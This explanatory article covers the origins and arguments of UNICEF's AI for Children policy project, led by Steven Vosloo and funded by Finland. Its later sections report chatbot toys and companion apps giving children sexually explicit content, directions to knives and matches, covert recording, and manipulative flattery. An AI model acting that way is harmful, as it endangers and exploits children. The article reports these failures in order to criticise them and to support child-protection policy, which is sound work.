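# Steven Vosloo and the launch of UNICEF's AI for Children project

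## How did the project begin, and what did Vosloo and Finland contribute?

AI for Children is a project of UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children. Its purpose is to get governments and companies to take children's rights into account when they write policy on artificial intelligence or build AI systems. Steven Vosloo, a digital policy specialist, led the first phase, from 2019 to 2021, and the Government of Finland funded it. The main product was the Policy Guidance on AI for Children, which UNICEF issued as a draft in September 2020 and has revised twice since.

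UNICEF's *Growing up in an AI world* presents the guidance as the UN's first AI policy guidance to focus on children. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, in *Finland helps to safeguard child rights in the digital world*, called it the first of its kind. UNICEF wrote the guidance and Finland paid for it, so neither is disinterested, but the claim is plausible. Others had done research on the subject. In *Developing policy guidelines for AI and child rights*, a 2019 session at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's yearly meeting on internet policy, Sandra Cortesi of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center described spending about a year gathering the evidence on young people and AI. But a ministry drafting an AI strategy needed something more like instructions than research.

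UNICEF works in more than 190 countries and relies entirely on voluntary contributions, according to its *Funding Compendium 2025*. Donors earmarked about 80 per cent of its $7.2 billion income in 2020 for specific purposes, based on figures in its *Funding Compendium 2020*. That leaves limited unrestricted money for a new subject, which is probably one reason a single government's backing mattered so much to this project.

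UNICEF takes its mandate from the Convention on the Rights of the Child, the 1989 treaty that sets out the rights of everyone under 18 and the duties of the states that ratify it. Kochi, Bernstein and Ghei (2018) wrote in *Generation AI* that 196 countries had ratified it and called it the most ratified convention of its kind. It covers political rights as well as physical and social needs. The principles that run through it require states to treat children without discrimination, protect their survival and development, consider their best interests and hear their views. Because these duties fall on states, the treaty affects toy makers and video platforms mainly through what governments do, so government policy on AI is the obvious place to start.

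Plenty of AI policy already existed by 2018. China had published an AI plan in 2017, and France and the European Union had followed. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, had sorted the national AI strategies into eight policy areas, and Vosloo later pointed out that much of the attention went to research, industry and talent. Google had guidelines on responsible AI. The human rights groups Amnesty International and Access Now were promoting the Toronto Declaration, on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning. UNICEF's *Policy guidance on AI for children* (2020) reported over 60 countries with AI policy initiatives and over 160 sets of AI principles. Children received very little attention in any of this work.

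### From smart toys to a policy plan

UNICEF's work on children and AI began in its innovation office. In 2018 that office and the World Economic Forum started the Generation AI initiative with UC Berkeley, the consultancy Article One Advisors, the law firm Baker McKenzie, Microsoft and others. UNICEF's *Generation AI* set out a plan for several years of consultation, leading to recommendations for governments, companies and caregivers. A master's course at Berkeley and an evidence review by Baker McKenzie would supply the research.

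The first workshop, which the World Economic Forum held in May 2018, kept to smart toys and home devices. As Kochi and colleagues recount, the group agreed on five measures:

- Children should own their data, and companies should return and delete it when a child leaves a platform.
- Families should have a right to see what a company has collected about their child.
- Standards bodies such as the IEEE, the engineers' association, should write global standards.
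- There should be some means of enforcing those standards.
- The law should impose a duty of care.

The World Economic Forum's AI team continued work on several of these. The Generation AI community later hosted the Smart Toy Awards, which the Forum's *Smart Toys* covers.

The wider agenda was still loosely defined when UNICEF took it to the Internet Governance Forum in Paris. Digital Watch's *Children and AI securing child rights for the AI generation* (2018) dates the session to 13 November. Jasmina Byrne, who worked on policy at UNICEF, moderated, and Jennie Bernstein of the innovation office gave the main presentation. According to the captions of the Internet Governance Forum's *Children and AI* (2018), Bernstein described a new initiative that was still exploratory and that she expected to take many years. She also acknowledged that its case studies so far came mostly from the global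 north.

Vosloo spoke briefly after Bernstein and Cortesi. He said he was on Byrne's team, which worked on children's digital skills and was working closely with Bernstein's team. He thought some of the AI that children encounter is harmless, such as autocorrect or map directions. He was more worried about schools, where software that has recorded a child struggling with maths in grade 7 might permanently steer that child away from a career. He ended by asking what policies would involve children as co-creators in the design of AI, and how UNICEF could get companies and governments to keep the Convention central to their products.

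The hardest question came from an audience member from Germany's youth forum, who asked why people should make decisions about children if AI might make them better. The questioner had only recently been diagnosed with ADHD and thought an AI system might have caught it 20 years earlier. Vosloo called it a good question. He answered that one can, at least in theory, ask a person to account for a decision, whereas nobody understands what happens inside a "black box". That is a fair objection to opaque systems, but it doesn't answer the question for systems whose decisions can be explained. Cortesi, who answered next, agreed that in many areas AI would decide better than a human.

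On the session's official Internet Governance Forum page, UNICEF said its next steps would be a literature review, case studies, a road map, and policy recommendations for governments, companies and parents or caregivers.

Two weeks later, on 28 November, the second Generation AI workshop met in San Francisco with people from universities, the UK government and firms such as Cisco and Salesforce. Six Berkeley students opened with case studies on YouTube Kids, smart toys, robots in education, and surveillance. Participants then invented newspaper headlines from 2020, good and bad, and worked back from them to possible projects. Kochi and colleagues list six:

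- policies to require representative training data
- standards for AI in education and health
- tools to give teenagers control of their data
- a child-rights rating for platforms
- a recommendation algorithm that would optimise for something like curiosity instead of clicks
- a communications campaign

A general policy guide for governments was not among the six, although recommendations to governments had been part of the initiative's plan.

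Vosloo explained why his team turned to such a guide in the Internet Governance Forum session of November 2019. The Berkeley work had led to the Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence and Child Rights, and his team was particularly interested in its recommendation that governments build children's rights into their national AI plans. The team reviewed those plans, found little about children, and designed the guidance to address that gap.

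UNICEF set out the plan in a four-page concept note in March 2019, with Vosloo and Byrne as the contacts. The plan had four goals. The first was to make decision-makers, including those inside UNICEF, aware of AI and child rights. The second was to give them usable guidelines, which might cover anything from the certification of child-friendly algorithms to transparency in systems that allocate welfare benefits. The third was to create a tool that UNICEF's country offices could use in talks with governments. The fourth was to produce guidelines that could be tested. UNICEF planned for a few countries to adopt the guidance early, so that their experience could inform later versions and serve as case studies for others.

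The primary audience was government policymakers, in ministries from justice to health, and decision-makers in technology companies. Think tanks and research institutes were the secondary audience. Parents and caregivers, whom Bernstein had called a target audience in Paris, were no longer included. Leaving them out made sense if the aim was to change national strategies and company policies, but it meant that others would have to address the people who buy smart toys.

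The project proper started with a workshop at UNICEF's New York headquarters on 26 and 27 June 2019. In *#ai4children workshop recap*, Vosloo (2019) called it the start of a two-year initiative.

### Vosloo and his colleagues

Vosloo came to AI policy from mobile learning. His author profile at the World Economic Forum lists a research fellowship at Stanford, followed by three years as a fellow of the Shuttleworth Foundation, a South African philanthropy. There he led a project on whether mobile phones could get young people to read and write more. In September 2009 the project published Kontax, a novel for phones in English and isiXhosa. He later promoted mobile apps at mLab Southern Africa, an incubator, set up the mobile learning programme at UNESCO (the UN's education and science agency), and ran the mobile side of Pearson South Africa's innovation lab. He then returned to UNESCO, in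 Paris, to study how digital tools could serve people with low skills and low literacy. He has a master's in information systems from the University of Cape Town, according to OEB's conference profile, *Steven Vosloo*.

Vosloo was an education technologist, not an AI researcher, and had long experience designing for people whom most designers overlook. By November 2018 he was UNICEF's digital policy specialist. He now works at Innocenti, UNICEF's research and evidence office in Florence, where FOSI's *Steven Vosloo* gives his title as digital foresight and policy specialist.

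Tech Policy Press' contributor page, *Steven Vosloo*, accurately describes him as the lead of the AI for Children project, but that title can suggest a larger role than he had. The innovation office created Generation AI, and Bernstein was explaining it in public while Vosloo was still introducing himself as a member of Byrne's team. Byrne, his chief, had helped to create Global Kids Online, a research programme on children's use of digital technology in many countries, according to MyData's *Jasmina Byrne*. She also chaired the public sessions where UNICEF first presented the work. Laurence Chandy, the director responsible for data, research and policy, was senior to her.

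*Towards Global Guidance on AI and Child Rights*, UNICEF's web page for the New York workshop, gives the agenda. Chandy welcomed the participants. Vosloo, Brent Barron of CIFAR and Elif Sert, one of the Berkeley students from San Francisco, made the opening case that the subject was urgent. Byrne moderated the panel on national AI policies and, on the second day, presented the next steps. Henrietta Fore, UNICEF's executive director, closed the meeting.

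Four people wrote the guidance, according to the acknowledgements in UNICEF's 2020 draft: Virginia Dignum, a professor at Umeå University in Sweden; Klara Pigmans of the AI organisation ALLAI; and Vosloo and Melanie Penagos of UNICEF. Chandy and Byrne guided their work. Two other colleagues, Katarzyna Pawelczyk and Maria Jose Ravalli, devised and ran the consultation with children. Vosloo led the project day to day, spoke and wrote for it, and co-wrote its main text. He did not found it alone, and in the 2018 and 2019 sessions he spoke of it as shared work.

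### The partners and Finland's support

An advisory board of eleven people from six organisations backed the draft:

| Organisation | Members of the 2020 advisory board |
|---|---|
| 5Rights Foundation (UK children's digital rights charity) | Beeban Kidron |
| Berkman Klein Center, Harvard | Sandra Cortesi, Urs Gasser |
| IEEE Standards Association | Alpesh Shah, John C. Havens, Konstantinos Karachalios |
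| PricewaterhouseCoopers UK | Maria Luciana Axente |
| UNICEF Finland | Jussi Kivipuro |
| World Economic Forum | Eddan Katz, Kay Firth-Butterfield, Seth Bergeson |

All six are based in Europe or North America, although the guidance is meant for the whole world. UNICEF's current project page, *AI for children*, lists a slightly different group of early advisers, including Alexandre Barbosa of Cetic.br, a Brazilian research centre, and Shafika Isaacs of the University of Johannesburg. The 2020 draft lists both as reviewers instead.

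UNICEF's published accounts of who the partners were differ slightly. On the New York event page, UNICEF said it was working in partnership with the IEEE Standards Association and listed the Government of Finland as a participating organisation. In his recap, three days after the workshop ended, Vosloo named both Finland and the IEEE Standards Association as partners. On the current project page, UNICEF describes Finland as the partner and supporter of the early phase and the IEEE as a collaborator. UNICEF has not explained the difference. The March concept note did not mention Finland.

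The 2020 acknowledgements describe Finland's contribution as "funding and technical support" from its foreign ministry. Neither the ministry nor UNICEF gives the amount or date of the grant in its public accounts of the project. In May 2019, a month before the New York workshop, the ministry's announcement *UNICEF Deputy Executive Director to visit Finland* listed its core funding for UNICEF, as well as EUR 16.2 million since 2015 for children affected by the war in Syria, EUR 2 million for water and sanitation in Afghanistan, and support for UNICEF's Innovation Fund, but not the AI project.

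The clearest precedent is the Innovation Fund, which puts early-stage money into start-ups that build open-source technology in the countries where UNICEF works. Finland became the fund's fourth investor, with EUR 1.5 million (UNICEF, 2016). It had therefore already funded UNICEF's experiments with technology before anyone proposed a policy guide on AI.

Jarmo Sareva, the foreign ministry's ambassador for innovation, was the person behind Finland's involvement. He spoke on Finland's AI policy in New York and opened the second workshop, in Helsinki, that November. Vosloo (2019) reported in his Helsinki *#ai4children workshop recap* that Sareva tied the partnership to Finland's support for the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. In a 2021 article by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, Sareva gave a more personal reason, saying that people have a right to childhood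 as a special stage of life and that AI that commercialises it takes society in the wrong direction. The ministry also had national reasons. Finland was among the first countries to publish an AI strategy, and the project gave Finnish organisations, including Helsinki University Hospital, a part in testing the guidance.

Some of the technical support was probably of this kind, though neither side has itemised it. Finland also co-hosted UNICEF's online *Global Forum on AI for Children* (2021), which marked the end of the two years. When UNICEF decided to open two innovation hubs in Helsinki, Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs cited the AI guidance and the Innovation Fund as examples of earlier cooperation between Finland and UNICEF (*UNICEF innovation activities to Finland*).

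Aki Enkenberg, a senior specialist at the Finnish foreign ministry, sits on the project's current advisory group. Finland's latest grant to UNICEF, EUR 26.5 million for 2026 to 2028, funds the Helsinki hubs and Innocenti, but the announcement does not mention AI for Children by name.

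## What did the memorandum on AI and child rights say?

*Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence and Child Rights*, by Cardinal-Bradette, Chavez-Varela and colleagues, surveys how AI was already affecting children in 2018 and 2019, then offers advice to the adults responsible. UNICEF commissioned it from the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley's law school under Generation AI, before the policy project existed. It uses case studies from home, play and school to examine where AI offers the greatest opportunities for children's rights and where it poses the greatest risks.

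Eight people wrote the memorandum, and Vosloo was not one of them. Six were the students who had presented at the San Francisco workshop: Elif Sert, Olivia Koshy, Mélina Cardinal-Bradette, Malhar Patel, Samapika Dash and Pearlé Nwaezeigwe. Their case studies from the workshop became the memorandum's material. The other two were Diana Chavez-Varela and Andrea Trewinnard. Alexa Koenig of the Human Rights Center supervised the team, and Jennie Bernstein of UNICEF edited the drafts.

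The published summary dates the research to autumn 2018, while UNICEF's web page also includes the spring semester of 2019. The longer period is more likely, because Kochi and colleagues still described the work as exploratory in December 2018.

### Home, school and play

The home case is YouTube, whose recommendation system predicts which video will keep a viewer watching and learns from what that viewer does next. A small child who watches the same kind of clip repeatedly gives the system a strong signal to supply more of it. Kochi and colleagues noted that this can constrain a child's development or give a narrow picture of the child's interests and abilities. The relevant articles of the Convention include Article 13, which gives children the freedom to seek information of all kinds; Article 16, which protects their privacy; and Article 17, which asks states to encourage guidelines against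 harmful material. The argument is based on how the product works, not on measured effects on children, but it gives good reason to worry about a system tuned for viewing time.

The memorandum covers adaptive learning, robots and surveillance in schools. Adaptive software uses a pupil's recorded answers to choose the next exercise, so a child who is struggling gets easier material or more practice. Robots can prompt pupils and answer them repeatedly, which a teacher of thirty children can't always do. Both could serve the right to education, particularly for children poorly suited to ordinary lessons. But they also build up a record of the child, which raises Vosloo's worry about the grade 7 maths pupil.

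Surveillance is harder to judge. Cameras that recognise faces or monitor behaviour might keep strangers out of a school, but children who know they are being watched may stop taking the small risks that learning involves. The memorandum cites a trial in New Delhi as a benefit of the technology, where face recognition identified almost 3,000 missing children in four days. That figure counts matches rather than reunited families, and judging how well the system worked would also require an error rate.

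The case on play concerns connected toys. Hello Barbie, a doll that Mattel launched in 2015, recorded a child's speech and sent it to a server, where software chose a reply from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. CloudPets were stuffed animals that carried voice messages between children and their families. Their maker left its database open on the internet, which exposed more than 800,000 accounts. That was a failure of ordinary data security and had little to do with AI, but it belongs in the memorandum because a toy that responds to speech has to collect speech, which must then be kept secure.

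The memorandum also asks, without answering, what a company owes a child who tells a toy about being abused. If the company listens to recordings, it may be able to get help, but it is also eavesdropping on every other child who owns the toy. If it doesn't listen, the child who confided in the toy gets no help from it. The Convention supports both sides, since Article 16 protects the child's privacy and Article 19 requires protection from abuse.

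### Findings and recommendations

The memorandum compared these cases with what companies and governments had promised, and found that neither corporate AI principles nor national AI strategies paid much specific attention to children. The 5Rights Foundation has similarly complained that many AI ethics guidelines do not address children at all. Its support is not quite independent, because it belongs to a UNICEF working group on AI and children's rights, probably the one the memorandum thanks for its advice. UNICEF's own review of the national strategies later had similar findings.

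The recommendations go to four audiences.

| Audience | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Companies | Involve parents, teachers, child psychologists and, where appropriate, children in design. Build in safety and privacy from the start. Have a plan for sensitive disclosures, such as a child's report of abuse. |
| Governments | Write children into national AI policy as holders of rights. Impose a duty of care on companies that handle children's data, with a remedy when they breach it. Run campaigns to explain children's privacy to parents. |
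| Educators | Consider AI tools that could help children with special needs. Avoid overusing face and behaviour recognition. |
| Parents | Think twice about products without clear data policies. Include children in decisions about their own data. Find out what AI the school uses. |

The advice to governments matters most, because without a duty of care the advice to companies is voluntary. The advice to parents is sensible but hard to follow, because few people buying a teddy bear can judge how its maker secures a database.

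Vosloo's team took up the memorandum's recommendation on national policy. Sert presented alongside Vosloo at the New York workshop. UNICEF built on the memorandum in its 2020 guidance, where it thanked Koenig.

The memorandum covers only applications designed for children, which made it a narrow base for a global policy. It leaves out systems that affect children without being made for them, which UNICEF's concept note of March 2019 had already included. For example, a government might use software to score families for welfare payments, and a wrong score could leave a child without meals or a home. The New Delhi trial doesn't fit the memorandum's focus on applications designed for children well, since the police were using face recognition, a general technology, on children.

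The examples are also mostly American, apart from New Delhi. Bernstein had admitted to a similar bias in Paris, and it matters because the guidance is also meant for ministries in poorer countries, where many children are more likely to encounter AI through a public service or a shared phone than through a talking doll. UNICEF's publication only summarises the students' memo, and the full version does not appear to be public, so it is difficult for outsiders to check the evidence behind each case.

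### Toys that talk with language models

Talking toys have changed considerably since the students used them as an example. Writers scripted everything Hello Barbie could say, so the main worries were what the doll recorded and where the recordings went. Newer toys use language models, which compose a new reply each time, so makers also have to worry about what the toy says. NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* reported in 2025 that Mattel, the maker of Hello Barbie, had partnered with OpenAI.

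The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that checks the toy market every year, first included AI-powered toys in 2025, when it tested four. Some would talk in depth about sexually explicit topics, and some told the tester where to find matches or knives. Privacy also remained a problem. Michigan Public (2025) reported PIRG's finding that the toys had few parental controls and collected a lot of data about their owners.

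Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies young people and technology, followed with an assessment of AI toys in January 2026. It found that more than a quarter of the toys' responses were unsuitable for children (Carley, 2026, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*). It advised adults to keep the toys away from children under 5 and to use "extreme caution" for those aged 6 to 13 (Klein, 2026, *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*).

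PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its November 2026 report, with mixed results. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes the two worst. The GoLabs AI Panda gave researchers a ten-point list of places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as 3, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although the company had said after the 2025 tests that it was carrying out a rigorous review. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as a conversation went on, so a parent who tries one for five minutes could easily miss the problem.

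FoloToy, which makes the Kumma bear, suspended sales in 2025 after PIRG's first tests. A year later, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, so better safeguards are possible, at least against the prompts PIRG tried.

The tests support the students' privacy concerns. The Curio Grok rocket and the Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, listened to nearby conversation whenever they were on. The Ropet also unexpectedly photographed a researcher, including in a "Minor Mode" that its maker claims prevents this.

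The testers were adults trying to find faults, so the results show what a toy can say but not how often a child will hear it. The samples were also small, and PIRG campaigns on the issue. But journalists have found similar failures. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an NBC News test in which reporters easily coaxed a plush cat into giving graphic accounts of historical atrocities. Even occasional failures like this are serious in a product that a three-year-old may take to bed.

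California has responded with Senate Bill 867, which bans making or selling toys that include a companion chatbot. The legislature passed it with one vote against, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, and the governor signed it on 10 September 2026. The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It defines a toy as a physical product designed, made or marketed for play by children under 16. The ban is due to start shortly, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*, and it expires on 1 January 2031. Padilla presents it as a pause to give lawmakers time to write proper standards.

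Critics think the bill goes too far. In testimony to the legislature, Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argued that it would deny children technology that might benefit them and discourage innovation and investment. Kumma gives the objection some weight, since the law treats a toy its maker has repaired the same as one that fails every year. But parents in a shop can't tell the two apart. A temporary ban seems a reasonable substitute until someone sets a test that toys must pass.

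Retailers have begun to act too. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent tests show they are safe. They had found more than 50 on Amazon's US site, priced from $29 to $499. By early December, Amazon had removed most of those aimed at children, but eBay had not followed. Giella (2026) reported in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that brands must now get Amazon's approval before they sell AI toys and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, the advocacy group that announced the removals, said it was still unclear how the approval would work.

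The groups' letter also shows a weakness in rules that cover only children's products. Many listings promoted toys for children as young as 3 while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. The letter also mentions a plush bunny, sold for three-year-olds, that could connect to ChatGPT, whose terms set a minimum age of 13, according to Daily Voice. California's law should cover most of these toys because its coverage depends on marketing as well as design. It would not cover the AI companions for adults that Giella notes remained on sale at Amazon, and nothing stops a child from using one.

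Nobody has settled what should happen when a child tells a toy about abuse, and language models have made the problem harder. Hello Barbie's replies were scripted, so Mattel could decide in advance what it would say. With a newer toy, one company may supply the language model and another the toy itself. R.J. Cross of PIRG complains that some AI companies say their chatbots are not for children, yet let toy makers use them and leave the makers to handle safety. If a child confides in such a toy, it isn't obvious which company should notice or whom it should tell. California's law keeps the toys off the market until 2031 without settling the question.

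## Why did Vosloo say AI policy needed to single out children?

Vosloo thought that governments and companies were writing AI policy with adults in mind, and that what works for an adult often doesn't work for a child. He made parts of this argument in talks, interviews and articles. Other parts come from unsigned texts, mainly the concept note UNICEF (2019) wrote to launch the project. He probably contributed to the note, since he was one of its two contacts and repeated much of it in public, but its wording is UNICEF's.

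### The arguments

In the concept note, UNICEF objected that technology companies' guidelines on responsible AI focus on "people (i.e. adults)". At the Internet Governance Forum in Berlin in November 2019, Vosloo said that AI principles were all starting to look the same and were usually written with the "human adult" in mind. His team was asking what each principle would mean for a "human child". For transparency, a written notice may tell an adult how a system uses personal data, but a six-year-old needs something else, such as an animation. Medicine is a more serious example. In the 2020 draft guidance, which Vosloo co-wrote, UNICEF warned that treatments based on adults' data could expose children to unknown risks.

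Children were also already using AI, whether or not it was designed for them. In *Digital Child's Play*, a 2021 UN News interview, Vosloo said that around a third of all online users are children, and that younger ones often use social media and video platforms built for other people. In Berlin he had described an imaginary 15-year-old in Finland who reads a Facebook news feed, plays with Instagram's face filters and asks Alexa things she might not ask her parents. She doesn't know which of these use AI, and companies store and sell her data as they would an adult's.

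In an article for Tech Policy Press in November 2021, Vosloo and his UNICEF colleague Melanie Penagos compared AI with food, car seats and toys, all of which governments regulate with children in mind. (UNICEF had published a version without their names six days earlier.) The comparison is good but slightly overstated. The draft guidance itself pointed to the EU's data protection law, which gives children's data specific protection, and to the UK's design code for online services that children use.

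AI can affect children who never use a computer. Byrne's example in the UN News interview was the algorithm that the UK government used in 2020 to predict school leavers' final grades. It discriminated against many children from minority communities, and the government had to abandon it. Under the draft guidance, all of UNICEF's requirements therefore apply to a system if children interact with it, if its makers designed it for children, or if it affects them.

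Vosloo called children the most vulnerable part of the population, and also the part with the most potential. According to the draft guidance, young children may not understand what privacy is and so may tell a device too much, and children of any age are less likely to have an advocate, a way to complain or the means to correct wrong information about themselves. These problems are separate, since a 17-year-old may understand AI better than her teachers and still have no say over the software her school uses.

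Children will also live with the results the longest. In the concept note, UNICEF wrote that they will "inherit the future world of AI". Vosloo, who had already given the example of the grade 7 maths pupil, said in 2021 that profiling could "set their whole life course on a different direction". Long exposure increases the benefits as well as the harms, so it is a reason to take particular care with children but little help in deciding what the rules should be.

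The last argument was about timing. UNICEF (2019) billed Vosloo's opening talk at the New York workshop as "AI and Child's rights policy - It's urgent". In *What do national AI strategies say about children?*, Penagos (2020) counted more than 25 national strategies from the previous three years and about 35 more in development. A ministry is much more likely to add a chapter on children before it publishes its strategy than after.

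### Why human rights for everyone were not enough

Vosloo pointed to a human rights precedent for giving children their own rules. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 already covered everyone, but states still wrote the Convention on the Rights of the Child. He said in Berlin that the Convention came "on top of that" because children have special needs, and he wanted the same thinking applied to the digital world. UNICEF had used the same analogy in the concept note.

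The Convention adds provisions that adults mostly don't need. For example, it makes a child's best interests a guide for other people's decisions, whereas the law generally lets adults judge their own interests. It also gives children a right to play.

The precedent shows that a universal rule can leave gaps for children, but not that AI needs another set of children's rules, because the Convention now exists and applies whatever the technology. UNICEF seems to have recognized this, writing that the guidance was meant to help governments and companies apply existing principles to children, not to add another set. The analogy also overstates the guidance's force, since the guidance is voluntary and the Convention binds the states that ratify it.

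The Convention also led UNICEF to ask for more than protection. The draft guidance groups children's rights under three headings: protection ("do no harm"), provision ("do good") and participation ("include all children"). If protection were the only aim, the simplest policy would be to keep children away from AI.

In his Berlin talk, Vosloo described a second imaginary child, Emma, to show what children would lose as a result. She is the 15-year-old's baby sister, born that day with a rare cancer that doctors catch early thanks to AI. She grows up in rural Finland with virtual tutors. She knows whether a person or a machine has made a decision about her and has someone to take it up with. Vosloo, who credited the slides to a colleague, admitted that this was a utopia.

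Participation matters to UNICEF because it sees children as people with views and rights of their own, rather than "passive objects of care and charity". In the Internet Governance Forum's *AI & Child Rights* (2023), Vosloo said the early national strategies, when they mentioned children at all, treated them as needing protection or as a future workforce. He agreed that children need protection, but said they have other needs too.

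The three aims can conflict. A health system needs plenty of data about children to work well for them, but collecting it takes away some of their privacy. UNICEF acknowledged this in the draft and left governments and companies to decide how to balance the aims.

### Had AI policy really neglected children?

UNICEF had little evidence at first. For the concept note, it had made only "an initial review of one collection of national AI strategies", Tim Dutton's 2018 overview. UNICEF reported that even ambitious governments such as China and France made little or no mention of children, and it qualified the general claim with "it appears".

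Vosloo's team then did a fuller review. It read the national strategies against four categories of its own instead of CIFAR's eight:

- improving children's quality of life and the services they receive
- protecting their data and privacy
- teaching them strong AI skills
- preparing them for work

In Berlin, Vosloo showed a chart of early results in which darker colours meant more attention, and he described the results as "a fairly light touch". He added that 19 sets of ethics principles had mostly dealt with children's data and privacy.

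The final results came out in September 2020. Penagos reported that one of the 20 strategies had no meaningful mention of children and that barely a handful spent more than 1,000 words on the four categories. Governments that mentioned children's rights usually meant access to education and health care. They generally left out protection from discrimination, abuse and exploitation, and also freedom of expression and access to information. The draft guidance from the same month counts 19 strategies instead of 20, which doesn't affect the finding.

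UNICEF's *National AI strategies and children* (2020), the policy brief on the review, cautions that the strategies vary in length and maturity, so UNICEF did not compare countries. Giving the word counts as a share of each strategy's text would have been more informative, since a thousand words is a much larger part of a ten-page strategy than of a 200-page one.

A bigger problem is that counting words measures how much a government discussed children, not how well it protected them. A strategy with several pages on coding lessons would score better than one that protected children through strict privacy rules for everyone but never mentioned them. UNICEF also said openly that it wanted the brief to draw attention to the gap, so the brief is partly a campaign document.

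Still, the students at Berkeley had reached a similar conclusion in the memorandum. *Education for AI, not AI for Education*, an academic analysis of 24 national strategies, found that the use of AI in education was largely absent from them. Even Colombia, which had thought about children more than most countries, gave nearly all of that attention to their education and future jobs. Armando Guio, who advised its government on the strategy, told the Berlin session about plans for AI in schools, more creative ways of learning, support for high-performing pupils and the skills that employers want.

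UNICEF was right that governments rarely considered children's rights in their AI strategies, but its review can't show how much worse off children were as a result.

### The objections from Leiden

Legal scholars at Leiden University welcomed the draft guidance and shared its aim, but thought UNICEF had argued for that aim badly. They responded to the public consultation and set out their points in *Growing up with AI* on the Leiden Law Blog.

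The scholars' most damaging objection concerns why the draft singles out children. Many of its points apply equally to adults, who don't understand what happens to their data either, so perhaps enforcing everyone's rights properly would protect children well enough. If not, UNICEF needed to explain what makes children specifically vulnerable to AI, and the scholars found little in the draft beyond the observation that children are still developing. As an example of the detail they wanted, they said that software that claims to read emotions is doubtful for anyone but seems particularly ill-suited to children.

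UNICEF had given some details. It noted that face recognition matches children's faces less reliably, and it cited a 2018 BBC test in which two mental health chatbots, both supposedly suitable for children, mishandled reports of sexual abuse. But the scholars were largely right, because these examples are scattered through the draft and UNICEF didn't work out which dangers matter at which ages. A four-year-old who confides in a toy needs quite different protection from a 16-year-old whose university application goes through a screening algorithm.

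They also thought UNICEF took the benefits of AI for granted. They had taught online for months during the pandemic, found it exhausting and worried about solitude. Personalised learning might help, they wrote, but this was "not self-evident". They disliked the draft's slogan "AI must be for all children", because non-discrimination means treating children fairly and doesn't require giving every child AI. They feared that privileged families would get human attention while everyone else made do with technology.

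UNICEF has a reasonable answer to most of this. It recommended AI in schools only where evidence shows benefits without risks, and it doubted toy makers' claims about literacy and social skills. It also discussed unequal access at length, but its remedies are mainly better connections, skills and services, which don't help if poorer children get software while richer children get a teacher.

The scholars doubted how much children can help design AI, since children often can't judge its risks and parents may be too keen on a technical fix to notice them. The draft partly addresses this concern. UNICEF wanted children involved where appropriate, but also wrote that responsibility for data protection can never rest entirely with children, and that systems must protect them whether or not they understand how the systems work.

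UNICEF had less to say about whether AI is inevitable. One of its requirements is to prepare children for developments in AI. The scholars argued that this takes those developments for granted. They wanted designers and governments to ask first what problem needs solving and whether technology is the way to solve it. UNICEF did call for the political will to halt AI practices that harm children, even when the same systems benefit other groups. That would stop a harmful system, but the draft doesn't require anyone to show that the system was needed in the first place.

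The scholars also wanted more precaution, because AI's harm to a child may take years to appear. They pointed to the Council of Europe, which had recommended banning the automated profiling of children unless it serves the child's best interests or an overriding public interest. UNICEF relied instead on impact assessments, testing and monitoring, which work best when harm shows up quickly. By 2025 Vosloo publicly backed the stricter approach. *Beyond algorithms* (Vosloo and Aptel, 2025) explicitly called for the precautionary principle and argued that children should not get features whose safety is in doubt.

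The scholars also thought that a list of risks and opportunities misses the power of industry, including the surveillance and economic exploitation of children and technology companies' hold on their lives. UNICEF had acknowledged that commercial and political agendas shape AI, and it recommended oversight bodies and new laws where needed. But much of its advice to companies appeals to their self-interest, presenting child-centred AI as a market opportunity because customers want trustworthy products.

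Vosloo said more frankly in the UN News interview that decisions about AI often have to balance "a profit incentive versus an ethical one". His remedy was a commitment from senior managers and ministers. Neither he nor the draft explained why a company that earns its money from children's attention would make and keep such a commitment.

### Has the gap closed?

Generative AI has strengthened Vosloo's case. He said in 2023 that AI had moved from the background to the foreground, because children now talk to it directly. Vosloo and Aptel cite a UK survey in which the share of 13- to 18-year-olds using generative AI rose from 37 per cent in 2023 to 77 per cent in 2024.

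They also describe a more specific danger than anything in the 2020 draft. A flattering chatbot that knows a child's interests and fears can get the child to reveal more, which makes it more persuasive and able to learn still more. A shy child might come to prefer it to other people. They want clear age limits, restrictions on persuasive techniques and a complete ban on some uses by children. This answers much of the Leiden scholars' question about vulnerability, but the evidence is incomplete. Their main example of AI persuasion is an unauthorised experiment on Reddit, where AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. As they point out, the experiment did not involve children.

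More direct evidence comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. In *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025), Vosloo interviews Samia Firmino about her research on more than 100 AI companions, 11 of which she analysed in depth. When she told the apps she was a child, most responses raised serious safety concerns, and some chatbots immediately began explicit sexual conversations. Only one showed strong protections, including adjusting its answers to her age. Firmino also cites research showing that children are more likely than adults to treat chatbots as human.

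Policymakers were slow to take up the issue. According to an LSE blog post, the programme for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit barely mentioned children except as "the future". Researchers paid the issue more attention. *Won't somebody please (actually) think of the children?* (Collyer-Hoar and Rubegni, 2025) maps 161 sources on the ethics of AI for children.

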